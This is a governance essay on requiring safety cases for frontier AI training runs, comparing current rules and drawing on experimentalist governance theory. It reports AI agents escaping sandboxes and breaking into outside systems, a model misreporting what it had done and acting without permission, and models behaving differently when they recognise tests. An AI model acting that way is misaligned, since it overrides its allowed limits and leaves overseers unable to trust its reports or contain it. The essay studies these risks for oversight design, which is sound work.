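# Provisional safety case rules for frontier AI and the theory of experimentalist governance

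## Safety cases and the first rules that come close to requiring them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on safety cases. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) made an early argument for extending them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They argued that as these models improve, it matters more that developers can explain why their systems are safe enough. They also argued that safety cases could be used both by companies to regulate themselves and by governments to regulate companies.

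Nobody yet knows how to write a fully convincing safety case for a frontier model, so it is awkward to require one. Experimentalist governance, a theory of rule-making, offers a way to start anyway. Authorities set provisional goals, let the regulated parties decide how to meet them, compare their reports, and revise the goals accordingly. Whether that could work for frontier AI depends a good deal on what a safety case looks like in practice and how far the present rules are from requiring one.

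### An example

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took its definition of a safety case from the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. A safety case under this definition concerns "a given application in a given environment". A developer therefore argues that one use of a model is safe in one environment, not that the model is safe in general.

Suppose a company wants to train a coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs on its own, by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and receives rewards for success. The top claim might be that the chance of the agent breaking into any outside computer system during this training run is below one in 10,000. No test measures that directly. The developer therefore argues that harm needs several things to go wrong together, and makes a separate claim about each:

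- **Alignment.** The agent will seldom try to get out. The evidence is its behaviour in tests that tempt it to, plus a review of the training tasks for flaws that reward cheating.
- **Containment.** An attempt will almost always fail. The evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people or other models try to break out on purpose.
- **Monitoring.** If an attempt succeeds, the developer will notice and stop the agent before it does damage. The evidence is the share of planted violations that the monitor catches, and the time it takes to shut a job down.

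OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, already produces evidence of this sort. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to reach the live internet from inside its training systems. And Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports on a central switch that blocks all further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop it. (The 35 seconds start with the instruction. A full argument would need a second number, for how long the monitor takes to notice.)

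Some invented figures show how the parts bear on one another. Say the red team makes 3,000 attempts to escape and every one fails. By a standard statistical rule, zero failures in *n* trials puts the failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so here below one in 1,000 per attempt. Say also that the monitor misses one escape in 100. If the two safeguards fail independently, the chance that a given attempt gets past both is at most

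1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

That bound looks low for a single attempt, but the risk over the whole run depends on how often the agent tries. With 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one undetected escape could be about one in twenty, some 500 times the target. To get under one in 10,000, the developer would have to show that the agent will make no more than about ten attempts in the whole run. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that the two safeguards fail independently. An agent clever enough to find a hole in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where it runs, may also be clever enough to use the hole without alarming the monitor. If the two failures always came together, the bound per attempt would rise to one in 1,000.

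The case therefore depends heavily on the alignment claim, but the evidence for that claim comes from tests, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track how often this happens and to set limits beyond which a run may not proceed. Tracking helps, but it doesn't show what a model would do if it believed it was unobserved, and there is no accepted method for determining that. An honest developer would state this gap in the safety case and assess whether containment and monitoring are sufficient without the alignment claim, which on these figures they are not.

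### Stating the goal or prescribing the means

A regulator who required this document would be using a goal-based rule, which states the outcome and leaves the developer to choose and justify the means. A prescriptive rule specifies the means, as in "No training cluster may have live internet access." That example is realistic, since OpenAI called training without live access the responsible approach in November 2026.

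Prescriptive rules have the advantage that an inspector can check them. But they become outdated, and a company can comply with one while missing its purpose. In September 2026, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and queried a public chatbot, according to the blogger thezvi, who describes the incident from press reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. An inspector with a checklist might well have approved those restrictions the day before. A goal-based rule would have required OpenAI to argue in writing that its restrictions would hold against this particular agent, and the incident would then have refuted a specific claim based on specific evidence.

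A regulator that relies on safety cases needs someone who can tell a sound argument from one that is only well written. Many of the people best able to judge this are employed by the developers.

### What a frontier safety case cannot yet show

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI does not say that this documentation can amount to a safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

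This is a big concession, because a developer of AI models can carry over much less evidence from one model to the next, even between close relatives, than an aircraft maker can draw from years of flight with the same design. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had meant to release in the autumn of 2026, did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to the press interview that thezvi quotes, it was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI dropped the release. Tests can defeat a claim of safety, as these did, but establishing one is much harder, since a good result may mean only that the testers did not look in the right place.

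A related problem is that when a developer lists the ways things could go wrong and answers each, the reader cannot tell what the list leaves out. thezvi raises this worry about OpenAI's guidelines and concludes that a developer could follow all of them without having a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. An incident in July 2026 gives the worry some support. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later wrote that the incident showed why developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Any argument that relied mainly on the sandbox would have had a false central premise, however carefully its author had completed the rest.

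There is also no agreed theory of what would make a safety case sufficient. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety is probably infeasible, and that a safety case would ideally put a bound on the probability of catastrophe instead. But it offered only sketches of how such an argument might go, and expected that a full version could easily run to hundreds of pages. In March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still described the debate over frontier safety cases as nascent and set out to rethink its foundations.

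### What the present instruments require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is probably the public instrument that comes closest to requiring safety cases. It is a voluntary document that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory sends the AI Office, the supervisor within the European Commission, a Model Report on each model that poses systemic risk. In the report, the company justifies its view that the risks are acceptable and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This covers most of the basic structure of a safety case, but the Code does not require the claim-by-claim structure that would let a reader trace each conclusion to its evidence.

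In the United States, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Both laws let officials hold a company to a standard, but the company largely sets that standard itself, so a developer that publishes a thin framework and follows it has done most of what the law requires. The framework in which OpenAI explains how it meets SB 53 and the AI Act applies to models it has deployed externally and only in some cases to internal use, so the training run in the example above could fall largely outside it.

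At the federal level, Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and that it creates no new regulatory requirements. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI. The companies commit to internal controls over their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives all the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

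The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's clause on outside auditors, who are to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". A sandbox can operate exactly as its designers intended and still be too weak to contain the agent inside it. A safety case has to argue that the controls are strong enough, but the accord does not require the auditor to assess this.

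The companies may do more than the wording requires, and OpenAI has begun to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the access OpenAI has granted four outside evaluators, partly to meet its commitments under the accord. Among them, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. That work can help show whether the evidence is sound, which is much more useful than confirming that the controls are switched on.

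OpenAI's September guidelines are the most specific about how a safety argument gets challenged. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report by 卜, describes the procedure. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety documentation and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must reply. The documentation then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert by a deadline, the run pauses automatically. A new finding that undermines the argument triggers a plan to pause every run that depends on that argument. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and The Indian Express notes that they leave out internal and external deployment.

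| Instrument | What developers must do or have agreed to do | Legal force | Distance from a full safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the acceptance of systemic risks | Voluntary to sign; a route to compliance with binding law | Short: it calls for a justification but no claim-by-claim structure |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a risk framework; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents | Binding | Considerable: the company is judged mostly against its own framework |
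| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Binding | Considerable, for the same reason |
| White House Accord | Run internal controls, an internal check, an outside audit and board oversight | None | Long: the audit concerns whether controls work as intended, with no argument that they suffice |
| OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines | Document the safety argument before a training run, answer a written dissent, accept vetoes | None; company policy | Short in form, but for training only, and the company judges its own argument |

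Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a safety case by name, and the Code's signatories write Model Reports. OpenAI seems to be the only place where researchers need a document called a safety case before they can do the work. Raj reports that by November 2026 the company required them to link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. That is quick progress for something that was an aspiration in September, although some of the change in those six weeks may have come from calling more documents safety cases rather than from improving them. OpenAI approves the safety cases itself and doesn't need the agreement of any outside authority.

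Its leaders have since gone further and proposed that all developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* summarises the proposal. A government that adopted it would be imposing a safety case requirement, even if it used another name. The accord's signatories allow that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

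### The problem with writing the rule now

If a legislature had done so in the spring of 2026, its drafters would have followed the best practice of the moment and might reasonably have accepted a well-tested sandbox as the main evidence that a training run was safe. The Hugging Face break-in would have shown by the end of July that this was a mistake. There is no reason to think that drafters working today are free of equally large errors, even if they don't yet know what those errors are.

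Waiting also has a drawback that is easier to overlook. A few more years without a requirement might not bring anyone much closer to knowing what a good rule would contain. If the imagined rule had been in force, OpenAI would have had to file its reasons for trusting the sandbox before the agents got out. Officials could then have compared those reasons with what happened, found which claim was false, and asked other developers whether they were relying on the same one. Without a requirement, the public learns only what companies choose to publish afterwards.

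But while people learn from a flawed rule, they also come to depend on it. Developers hire staff to produce the evidence it requires, auditors build businesses around checking that evidence, and courts may come to treat compliance as proof of reasonable care. If the sandbox clause turned out to be wrong, many people would by then have reasons to keep it.

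## How experimentalist governance works

An experimentalist would have written the sandbox clause as a first guess and included a procedure for replacing it. The idea comes from American legal scholarship. In *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, Dorf and Sabel (1998) described a bargain they saw emerging in fields as different as nuclear power, community policing and military procurement. The people who do the work are free to try the solutions they prefer. In return, they report what they did and how it turned out to a coordinating agency, which bases its standards on the best practice that emerges.

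Charles Sabel, a law professor at Columbia, later developed this bargain with several co-authors, first for the European Union and then for international agreements. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, describe it most compactly, as a cycle of four steps. De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel (2013), in *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance*, count five features, mainly because they list open participation separately. They present these features as an ideal type, a pure model that real arrangements only approach.

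### The four steps

The cycle starts with a goal and a way to measure progress towards it. A central body sets both, together with the people who will carry out the work and outsiders with a stake in it. The goal is broad because nobody yet knows enough to make it precise. *Learning from Difference* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2007) gives EU examples such as full employment and "good water status". Without the measure, two countries could both claim to have clean rivers and nobody could tell which had done better.

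Next, those who carry out the work, known in the literature as "local units", choose their own methods. A local unit can be a national ministry, a company or the crew of a fishing boat. Sabel and Zeitlin want local units to have enough freedom to propose changes to the rule itself, which makes sense because they are usually the first to find out that a rule doesn't work.

In return for that freedom, the third step requires each unit to report regularly on its results and take part in a peer review, which compares them with the results of other units that pursued the same goal by different means. The comparison depends on variation between units, which an ordinary regulator might treat as a nuisance. If every unit used the same method, a review could show that the method had failed but not what to try instead.

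Finally, the participants revise the rule, and they can change the goal, the measure and the procedure. Ordinary performance standards also leave the means open, but their targets usually stay fixed. *Global Experimentalist Governance* (De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2014) uses as its main example the Montreal Protocol, the agreement on ozone-depleting chemicals that came into force in 1989. Its members began with a schedule for cutting certain chemicals and agreed to reassess the controls every four years. Committees of users, regulators and standard setters check each sector for substitutes. Where they find none, they can exempt an essential use or allow more time.

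The Protocol also shows that a provisional rule can be binding. Members had to meet the current targets even though everyone expected them to change, and countries that didn't join faced restrictions on trade in the chemicals. In this theory, "provisional" describes how long a rule should last, which doesn't affect how firmly an authority enforces it in the meantime.

Sabel and Zeitlin define the four elements as functions, so none of them requires a particular institution. A council of regulators could run the peer review in one field, and a specialised agency could run it in another.

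### Giving reasons to peers

In the usual model of accountability, which political scientists call the principal-agent model, a principal such as a legislature or ministry decides what it wants, writes a rule and checks whether others obey. This requires the principal to know what to ask for. If it doesn't, checking for obedience can do harm. De Búrca and colleagues point out that subordinates have an incentive to show that they comply with a rule whether or not it works, so the principal may never hear that the rule needs changing.

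Peer reviewers ask an organisation why it did things its way when others in its position did them differently. Sabel and Zeitlin call this dynamic accountability. The organisation passes if its peers, knowing the circumstances, find its reasons convincing or at least defensible.

The EU's 2002 rules on telecommunications, which Sabel and Zeitlin describe, give an idea of how this works from day to day. A national regulator that planned a measure affecting the single market had to send the draft to the European Commission and to the other national regulators, and take account of their comments. It could decline to follow a Commission recommendation on how to apply the rules, but then it had to explain why. (The Commission could also make it withdraw some measures altogether, so this was never purely a conversation among equals.)

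Dorf and Sabel would give courts a related job. A judge would ask whether the agency had collected what each participant learned and passed it on to the others, rather than try to work out what an ideal agency would have decided.

One weakness is that a review is only as demanding as the peers who carry it out. If every developer relied on the same kind of sandbox, each would find the others' reasons for doing so defensible.

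### When the cycle should work

Sabel and Zeitlin set two conditions for experimentalist governance. The first is strategic uncertainty, which means that policymakers recognise that they don't know how to reach their declared goals. If they knew, they could write an ordinary rule. The second is that power is spread widely enough that no single actor can impose its preferred solution without considering the others' views. An actor who could do so would have little reason to listen to anyone's report.

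In *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State*, Sabel and Simon recommend experimentalist governance where people are unsure both what the problem is and how to solve it. Sabel and Zeitlin (2012) argue in *Experimentalist governance* that policymakers in such fields can't set precise goals beforehand, so they have to discover them while solving the problem.

For international agreements, de Búrca and colleagues propose further conditions. Governments must agree on basic principles, and civil society must be deeply involved. The issue must also stay out of "high politics", by which they mean matters that governments control directly and in which mistakes have very serious consequences. Their classic example is the control of nuclear weapons during the Cold War, for which governments negotiated detailed treaties.

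Two failures show what happens when the conditions don't hold. The international financial institutions ran a poverty programme with broad goals, discretion for each country and a formal commitment to learn from experience. But the officials in charge were convinced that they already knew how to reduce poverty, and they took little interest in what the countries reported. The countries knew this and took part only as a formality. At the International Labour Organization, reformers tried from the mid-1990s to replace detailed conventions and annual expert reviews with something closer to the experimentalist cycle. The reform failed because employers' associations and trade unions, which each held a veto over policy, could not agree on concrete measures and did not want other groups to speak for workers and firms.

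Both bodies had most of the outward features of the cycle. An AI regulator that set up reports, reviews and revision dates could end up with the same thing.

### The penalty default

A company that honestly reports a weak safeguard invites criticism, and its competitors can learn from the report without sharing anything in return. If the company can stay out of the process and carry on as before, it probably will. Experimentalists therefore often rely on a penalty default, a deliberately unattractive fallback rule for parties that don't take part.

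A regulator who doesn't know how to write a good rule can still set a bad one, such as a ban, as the default and offer cooperation as the way out. De Búrca and colleagues describe the typical default as an outcome that none of the parties favours and that takes away much of their control over their own fate. They add that something similar can come from outside government, such as an effective consumer boycott.

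The parties also have to believe that the authority will apply the default. Suppose that honest participation would cost a company $10 million a year and that the default would cost it $100 million. If the company sees a one in 20 chance that the authority will apply the default, staying out has an expected cost of $5 million, so it stays out. If it sees a one in five chance, the expected cost is $20 million, so it joins. A harsher default does not necessarily help, because an authority may hesitate to apply a rule that does a lot of damage, and the company knows this.

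### Dolphins and tuna

In the eastern tropical Pacific, dolphins swim above schools of tuna. From the late 1950s, large fishing boats used the dolphins to find the fish and closed a huge net around both. The dolphins drowned unless the crew took precautions. De Búrca and colleagues trace the efforts to stop these deaths through each part of the cycle.

In 1972 the US Congress passed the Marine Mammal Protection Act, which required the American tuna fleet to reduce serious harm to dolphins to almost zero. Nobody knew precisely how to do that while still protecting the tuna stocks. The Act also banned imports of tuna from fleets that harmed more marine mammals than American standards allowed. To reach foreign boats, American officials turned to the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, a fisheries body that coastal states had founded in 1948. From 1976 the Commission arranged for observers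 to sail with the boats, count the dead dolphins and record the crews' techniques. The observers had no enforcement powers at first, and few boats took part.

That changed in 1984, when Congress required countries that exported tuna to the United States to show that they had comparable regulations. The American fisheries agency decided that joining the observer programme would be enough. Participation became broad, and the observers found that the problem was much worse than anyone had thought. The estimate of dolphins killed by non-American boats rose from 40,000 in 1985 to 112,000 in 1986, the first year of reliable observation. Most of the increase presumably came from better counting. If the Commission had punished the fleets for the higher number, captains would have learned to distrust the observers.

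The observers also learned why some crews killed fewer dolphins than others. Simple equipment could release dolphins from a closing net. Crews could also avoid the riskiest situations, such as setting a net at sundown, in strong currents or with faulty gear. The Commission interviewed fishers about what worked and shared the answers in workshops.

According to de Búrca and colleagues, crews took up the promising practices only once there was a credible threat of trade sanctions. In 1988 Congress imposed an embargo on tuna from any country that lacked a programme close to the American one. After a one-year grace period, the average number of dolphins a foreign fleet killed each time it set a net could be no more than 25% above the American average. The Commission then held seminars far more often, and many more people came.

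In 1992 the United States, Mexico, Venezuela and other states replaced this relative measure with an absolute one. Their La Jolla Agreement aimed to bring dolphin deaths across the fishery below 5,000 by 1999, less than a twentieth of the 1986 estimate for the foreign boats alone. Each qualified boat received an equal share of the total, so with 100 boats each could have killed at most 50 dolphins. A careless captain would use up only his own allowance. Every boat capable of setting nets on dolphins had to carry an observer, and the Commission nominated half of the observers. A review panel consisted of Commission staff, six government delegates, two people from industry and two from non-governmental organisations.

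The agreement was officially non-binding, yet all the signatories complied with it. Kill rates fell below the lowest rate the American fleet had ever achieved. This is the strongest evidence that the cycle did something threats alone could not have. A demand to come close to the American rate might explain why foreign boats reached about that rate, but not why they went below it. The two causes can't be cleanly separated, though, because the pressure and the teaching increased together after 1988.

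The penalty default became less useful over time. Earth Island, an American campaign group, wanted to ban all tuna caught by setting nets on dolphins. Greenpeace, the World Wildlife Fund and others disagreed because the alternative fishing methods caught large numbers of young tuna, which depleted the stock. Congress sided with Earth Island. A country could now cooperate fully and still lose the American market, so it had much less reason to cooperate. The agreement survived because the Mexican and Venezuelan fleets found buyers in Latin America and the EU who cared about dolphins but did not insist on complete protection.

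### Is it just coercion?

A sceptic could say that the foreign fleets in the dolphin case gave in because the United States threatened an embargo, and that the observers and workshops only filled in the details of ordinary coercion. Political scientists call this bargaining in the "shadow of hierarchy", where parties cooperate because a state is ready to impose a rule on them if they don't.

*Reflections on experimentalist governance* (Fossum, 2012) was part of a symposium on the theory edited by Sandra Eckert and Tanja Börzel. It accepts the cycle as a useful way to think about policymaking in complex and diverse systems, but questions how the cycle relates to hierarchical government, how well it captures what is distinctive about the EU, and what it does for democracy.

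Sabel and Zeitlin had already rejected the "shadow of hierarchy" label. In *Learning from Difference* they argue that the parties often fear a return to traditional rule-making that no longer works, because nobody would control the result. Their reply to the symposium, *Experimentalism in the EU* (2012), claims that experimentalist forms spread as the problem facing the state and other actors shifts from ignorance to uncertainty. An ignorant state can threaten firms that know the answer until they hand it over. Under uncertainty nobody knows the answer, so a threat can make firms look for it but won't help them work out where to look.

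The dolphin story partly supports this reply. In 1984 neither Congress nor the fleets knew how many dolphins were dying, and the threat led them to find out. By 1988, however, the arrangement was hard to distinguish from hierarchy, because Congress had a fairly exact idea of what it wanted, having modelled the required programme on American practice, and the embargo would have hurt the exporters far more than the United States. The 1992 agreement fits the experimentalist account better, since the fleets accepted a much stricter limit than the embargo had required.

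### Who gave the experts this authority?

The symposium also discussed whether experimentalism eases or worsens the EU's democratic deficit. Voters elect the legislators who pass laws, but when officials and experts keep revising a framework among themselves, it is less clear that anyone has authorised the result. Fossum holds that judging the theory's contribution to democracy requires more systematic attention to representation and representative democracy.

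Sabel and Zeitlin answer that public peer review weakens the experts' authority. A ministry that has to justify its choice against what other countries did gives its opponents at home much better material for contesting it. Experts who criticise one another in public also make it harder for any of them to present their judgement as final. But Sabel and Zeitlin concede that none of this automatically produces democratic outcomes. The argument also depends on the review being public. If the participants compared their reports in private, opponents could not use them, and Fossum's worry would remain unanswered.

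### Does it describe what the EU does?

Sabel and Zeitlin find the same pattern in EU telecommunications, energy, drug authorisation, food safety, financial services and many other fields. Verdun (2012), in *Experimentalist governance in the European Union*, sees the theory more narrowly, as an insight into policy areas where the EU institutions lack clear authority and the member states won't accept a single policy.

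A later, harsher criticism concerns how supporters of the theory read their evidence. In the European Union Studies Association's *Extending Experimentalist Governance*, a review of a book of that name, the reviewer accused the book's editor of cherry-picking details and of sometimes arguing against his own contributors' sceptical conclusions.

This criticism has some merit. De Búrca and colleagues call the failures at the labour organisation and in the poverty programme "pseudo-experimentalist", and warn readers not to count them as evidence against the theory. A theory is difficult to refute if its supporters reclassify its failures. It helps that they state the conditions under which they would expect failure, but they drew those conditions partly from the same failures and offered them as untested hypotheses. Sabel and Zeitlin also acknowledged in 2007 that they were describing institutions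 as their designers intended them, because the available evidence didn't allow a full assessment of whether the institutions worked. Supporters have since made more direct comparisons. For example, Zeitlin and Rangoni's *EU Regulation Between Uniformity, Differentiation, and Experimentalism* (2022) compares electricity with banking to examine when the approach is an efficient and legitimate alternative to uniform rules.

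For anyone designing AI rules, whether the experimentalist cycle improves results where people have used it matters more than whether the EU as a whole counts as experimentalist. The dolphin case is encouraging, but it covers only one fishery.

### From fishing boats to training runs

Each step has a fairly natural counterpart in a safety case regime. The right-hand column below shows a possible design, which no government has adopted.

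| Step | Tuna fishery | Safety case regime |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional goal and measure | Few dolphin deaths; a count of the dead | No break-ins to outside systems during training; escape attempts that the monitor missed, time to shut a job down |
| Discretion | Crews find ways to release dolphins and avoid dangerous sets | Developers choose their safeguards and argue that these suffice |
| Reports and peer review | Observers report from every boat; a mixed panel reviews the results | Developers file safety cases and report incidents; reviewers ask why one relies on a safeguard that another abandoned |
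| Revision | From "almost zero" to a relative rate, then to a fixed cap | The regulator changes the evidence it accepts, for example by no longer accepting a sandbox alone |
| Penalty default | Loss of the American market | No frontier training run without an official's permission |

The condition of uncertainty clearly holds for the most important question, which is what would make a safety case for a frontier model sufficient. But a regulator is also ignorant of facts that developers already know, such as how often their agents have tried to escape, how long the monitor took to detect the attempts, and which test results they chose not to publish. An ordinary reporting duty with penalties can obtain these facts, and there is no reason to make that duty provisional. The case for experiment applies to the uncertain questions, such as how much evidence of containment is enough. Pressing a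 developer for the right answer to those will only produce a more confident document.

Experimentalist governance can work even when developers know more than the regulator. Tuna captains knew far more about fishing than Congress did, but the Commission put observers on deck who could count dead dolphins. A safety case regime for frontier AI has no equivalent count, because it has to prevent the worst outcome from happening even once. It must rely on substitutes such as failed escape attempts, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. If the measure is poor, peers may learn very little from comparing their results, however carefully they do so.

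Placing an observer in an AI company is also harder than placing one on a ship. OpenAI's outside evaluators depend on the company for access. De Búrca and colleagues worry that outsiders in this sort of arrangement may soften their criticism to keep their access. An authority could reduce this risk by nominating some of the evaluators itself, as the Commission did with half of its observers.

The condition about power is less clearly met. It holds in the sense that no company can dictate a rule to all the others, and no government knows enough to dictate a good one. But Sabel and Zeitlin note that a single powerful player may be able to veto other people's solutions even when it can't impose its own. If one of the six companies that signed the White House Accord refused to take part in a review, the others would have much less to learn from. Competition gives each company a reason to withhold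 details that would help a rival, but also a reason to point out flaws in a rival's argument.

A penalty default could change that calculation, but neither the accord nor the state laws in California and New York provide one. The permission rule in the table would be slow and crude, roughly as a default should be. Developers could avoid it by filing safety cases and submitting to review. But they would have to believe that a government would delay its own leading companies. If they put the chance of that at one in 20, they might prefer to take the risk.

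The most serious objection comes from De Búrca and colleagues, who developed the theory. They think the approach is unlikely to thrive where parties are fighting over who gets what, penalty defaults are unavailable, and mistakes do serious, irreversible harm. All of these conditions arguably apply to frontier AI, which is also at least close to high politics, since a president signs accords with company heads about it. The fishery's mistakes could still be corrected after an estimated 112,000 dolphins died in a year. Some AI failures can be corrected too. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious, but people could recover and learn from it.

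To prevent failures that nobody could recover from, a regulator would need firm limits that don't wait for a round of peer review. It could leave the other rules open to experiment. Deciding which failures need firm limits is difficult, because an AI agent that escapes containment and does little harm may have used the same flaw as one that does a great deal.

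## Planned revision and the value of starting early

A rule that a regulator leaves open to experiment is useful only if someone later revisits it. Researchers outside the experimentalist tradition have studied this problem as planned adaptation. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, use the term for a policy that the authority commits in advance to reconsider from scratch, while making a systematic effort to gather new facts for the review. A closely related term, adaptive regulation, covers rules that officials keep updating as evidence comes in. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends it as the default for new technologies, because information about them is scarce at first and conditions keep changing.

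Planned adaptation requires less than experimentalism does. The goal normally stays fixed, often because a legislature has written it into law, and officials revise only the numbers or methods used to pursue it. The evidence can come from laboratories or accident investigators, so the regulated parties don't need freedom to try different methods. The authority also decides the changes itself, whereas in the tuna fishery the participating governments renegotiated the target.

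Under planned adaptation, AI training rules might keep "no break-ins to outside systems" as the goal but revise how much evidence of containment a developer must produce. An experimentalist would also let developers and outside reviewers argue that break-ins are the wrong thing to measure.

### How rarely agencies do it

McCray and colleagues searched American federal regulation for programmes that worked this way. They began with a 1992 exercise in which President George H. W. Bush gave every agency 90 days to re-examine its rules. A later summary covered nearly 40 agencies but yielded only eleven candidates. Lawyers and officials suggested twelve more, and nine government-wide initiatives brought the list to 32.

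The researchers then checked whether each initiative had happened and had changed anything substantial. More than half failed this test. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Of the remaining initiatives, some changed rules without studying their effects, while others studied effects but changed nothing. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of reports on its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which a report had led to a revision.

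The five programmes left were the air quality standards, aviation safety, the monitoring of drugs after approval, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The search was informal and could have missed others, so five out of 32 isn't a success rate. But the researchers were looking for examples, which makes the small number more discouraging.

The shortage persists despite official support. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, point out that every president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules. They attribute the slow progress partly to a mismatch between the institutions that carry out reviews and the reviews' goals, which may be to discard obsolete rules, improve a rule or learn how to regulate better. McCray and colleagues add that where planned adaptation exists, somebody outside the agency imposed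 it.

### The air quality reviews

The fullest example is the Environmental Protection Agency's programme of national limits for six common air pollutants. Congress amended the law in 1977 to require the agency to complete "a thorough review" of these standards by the end of 1980 and every five years after that, and to make whatever revisions are appropriate. The agency cannot revise the goal, which is to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and it may not consider the cost of meeting the limits.

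Bennear and Wiener (2021) describe the steps of a review in *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*. The agency publishes a plan listing the questions for the review. Its staff summarise the science that has appeared since the last review, estimate the remaining exposure and risk, and write a paper on the policy options. The public and an independent committee of scientists comment throughout. The head of the agency then decides whether to keep or change the limit, and any change has to go through ordinary rule-making.

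The people who assess the evidence are therefore partly separated from those who decide how to act on it. McCray and colleagues found this separation in all five programmes. This arrangement makes it harder for officials to bias the assessment when they dislike the decision it is likely to lead to.

The reviews have changed what the standards measure as well as the limits they set. The early standard for airborne particles was aimed at visible smoke and measured the total weight of particles in the air. Studies then linked illness more strongly to small particles, so the agency switched to measuring particles under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. A regulator that counts failed escape attempts by AI agents could similarly find that it needs to measure something else.

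Congress also funded a ten-year research programme to inform the coming particle reviews. McCray and colleagues think that encouraging such research is a main advantage of planned revision. Researchers and their funders have little reason to study a decision that everyone regards as permanent, but a scheduled review gives them one. The research mattered because, on the estimates they cite, particle controls account for roughly two-thirds of the measured benefits of all American regulation.

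The timetable has worked much less well. The agency has often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to proceed. Still, by 2010 it had completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. McCray and colleagues suggest that a longer interval might be adequate, given the pace of the science. That argument would be hard to make for frontier AI, because a review that took five years would probably concern models that developers no longer train.

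### Accidents and conditional approvals

A revision can also start with an accident instead of a set date, as it does in American aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident and also studies near misses. It recommends changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, decides whether to make them.

The board used to be part of the Department of Transportation. In 1974 cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft, and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations about the doors. Congress made the board independent the following year. It has since issued well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80% of them.

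This is a better model than a five-year calendar for events such as the Hugging Face break-in. But investigators learn from failures and near misses, so they can learn little from a safeguard that has never come under pressure.

Drug regulators have considered going further and using a provisional approval to produce the evidence. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye 2016) contrasts this approach, called adaptive licensing, with traditional licensing. Under adaptive licensing, a regulator approves a drug earlier but conditionally, and only for patients for whom the benefits justify the risks. It then monitors those patients more closely, through registries and electronic health records, and adapts the licence to what it finds. The closer monitoring is essential because the older American system relied heavily on doctors to report side effects, and busy doctors who suspected one had to question their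 own prescriptions and find time for the paperwork.

### What a uniform rule can teach

Suppose that from January every frontier developer has to run a second, independent monitor during training, and that undetected escapes fall by half over the year. The monitor may have caused the fall, but the models may also have become better aligned, or developers may have fixed their sandboxes after reading about someone else's accident. Because every developer was under the same rule, officials can compare only this year with last year, and much else in AI changes over a year.

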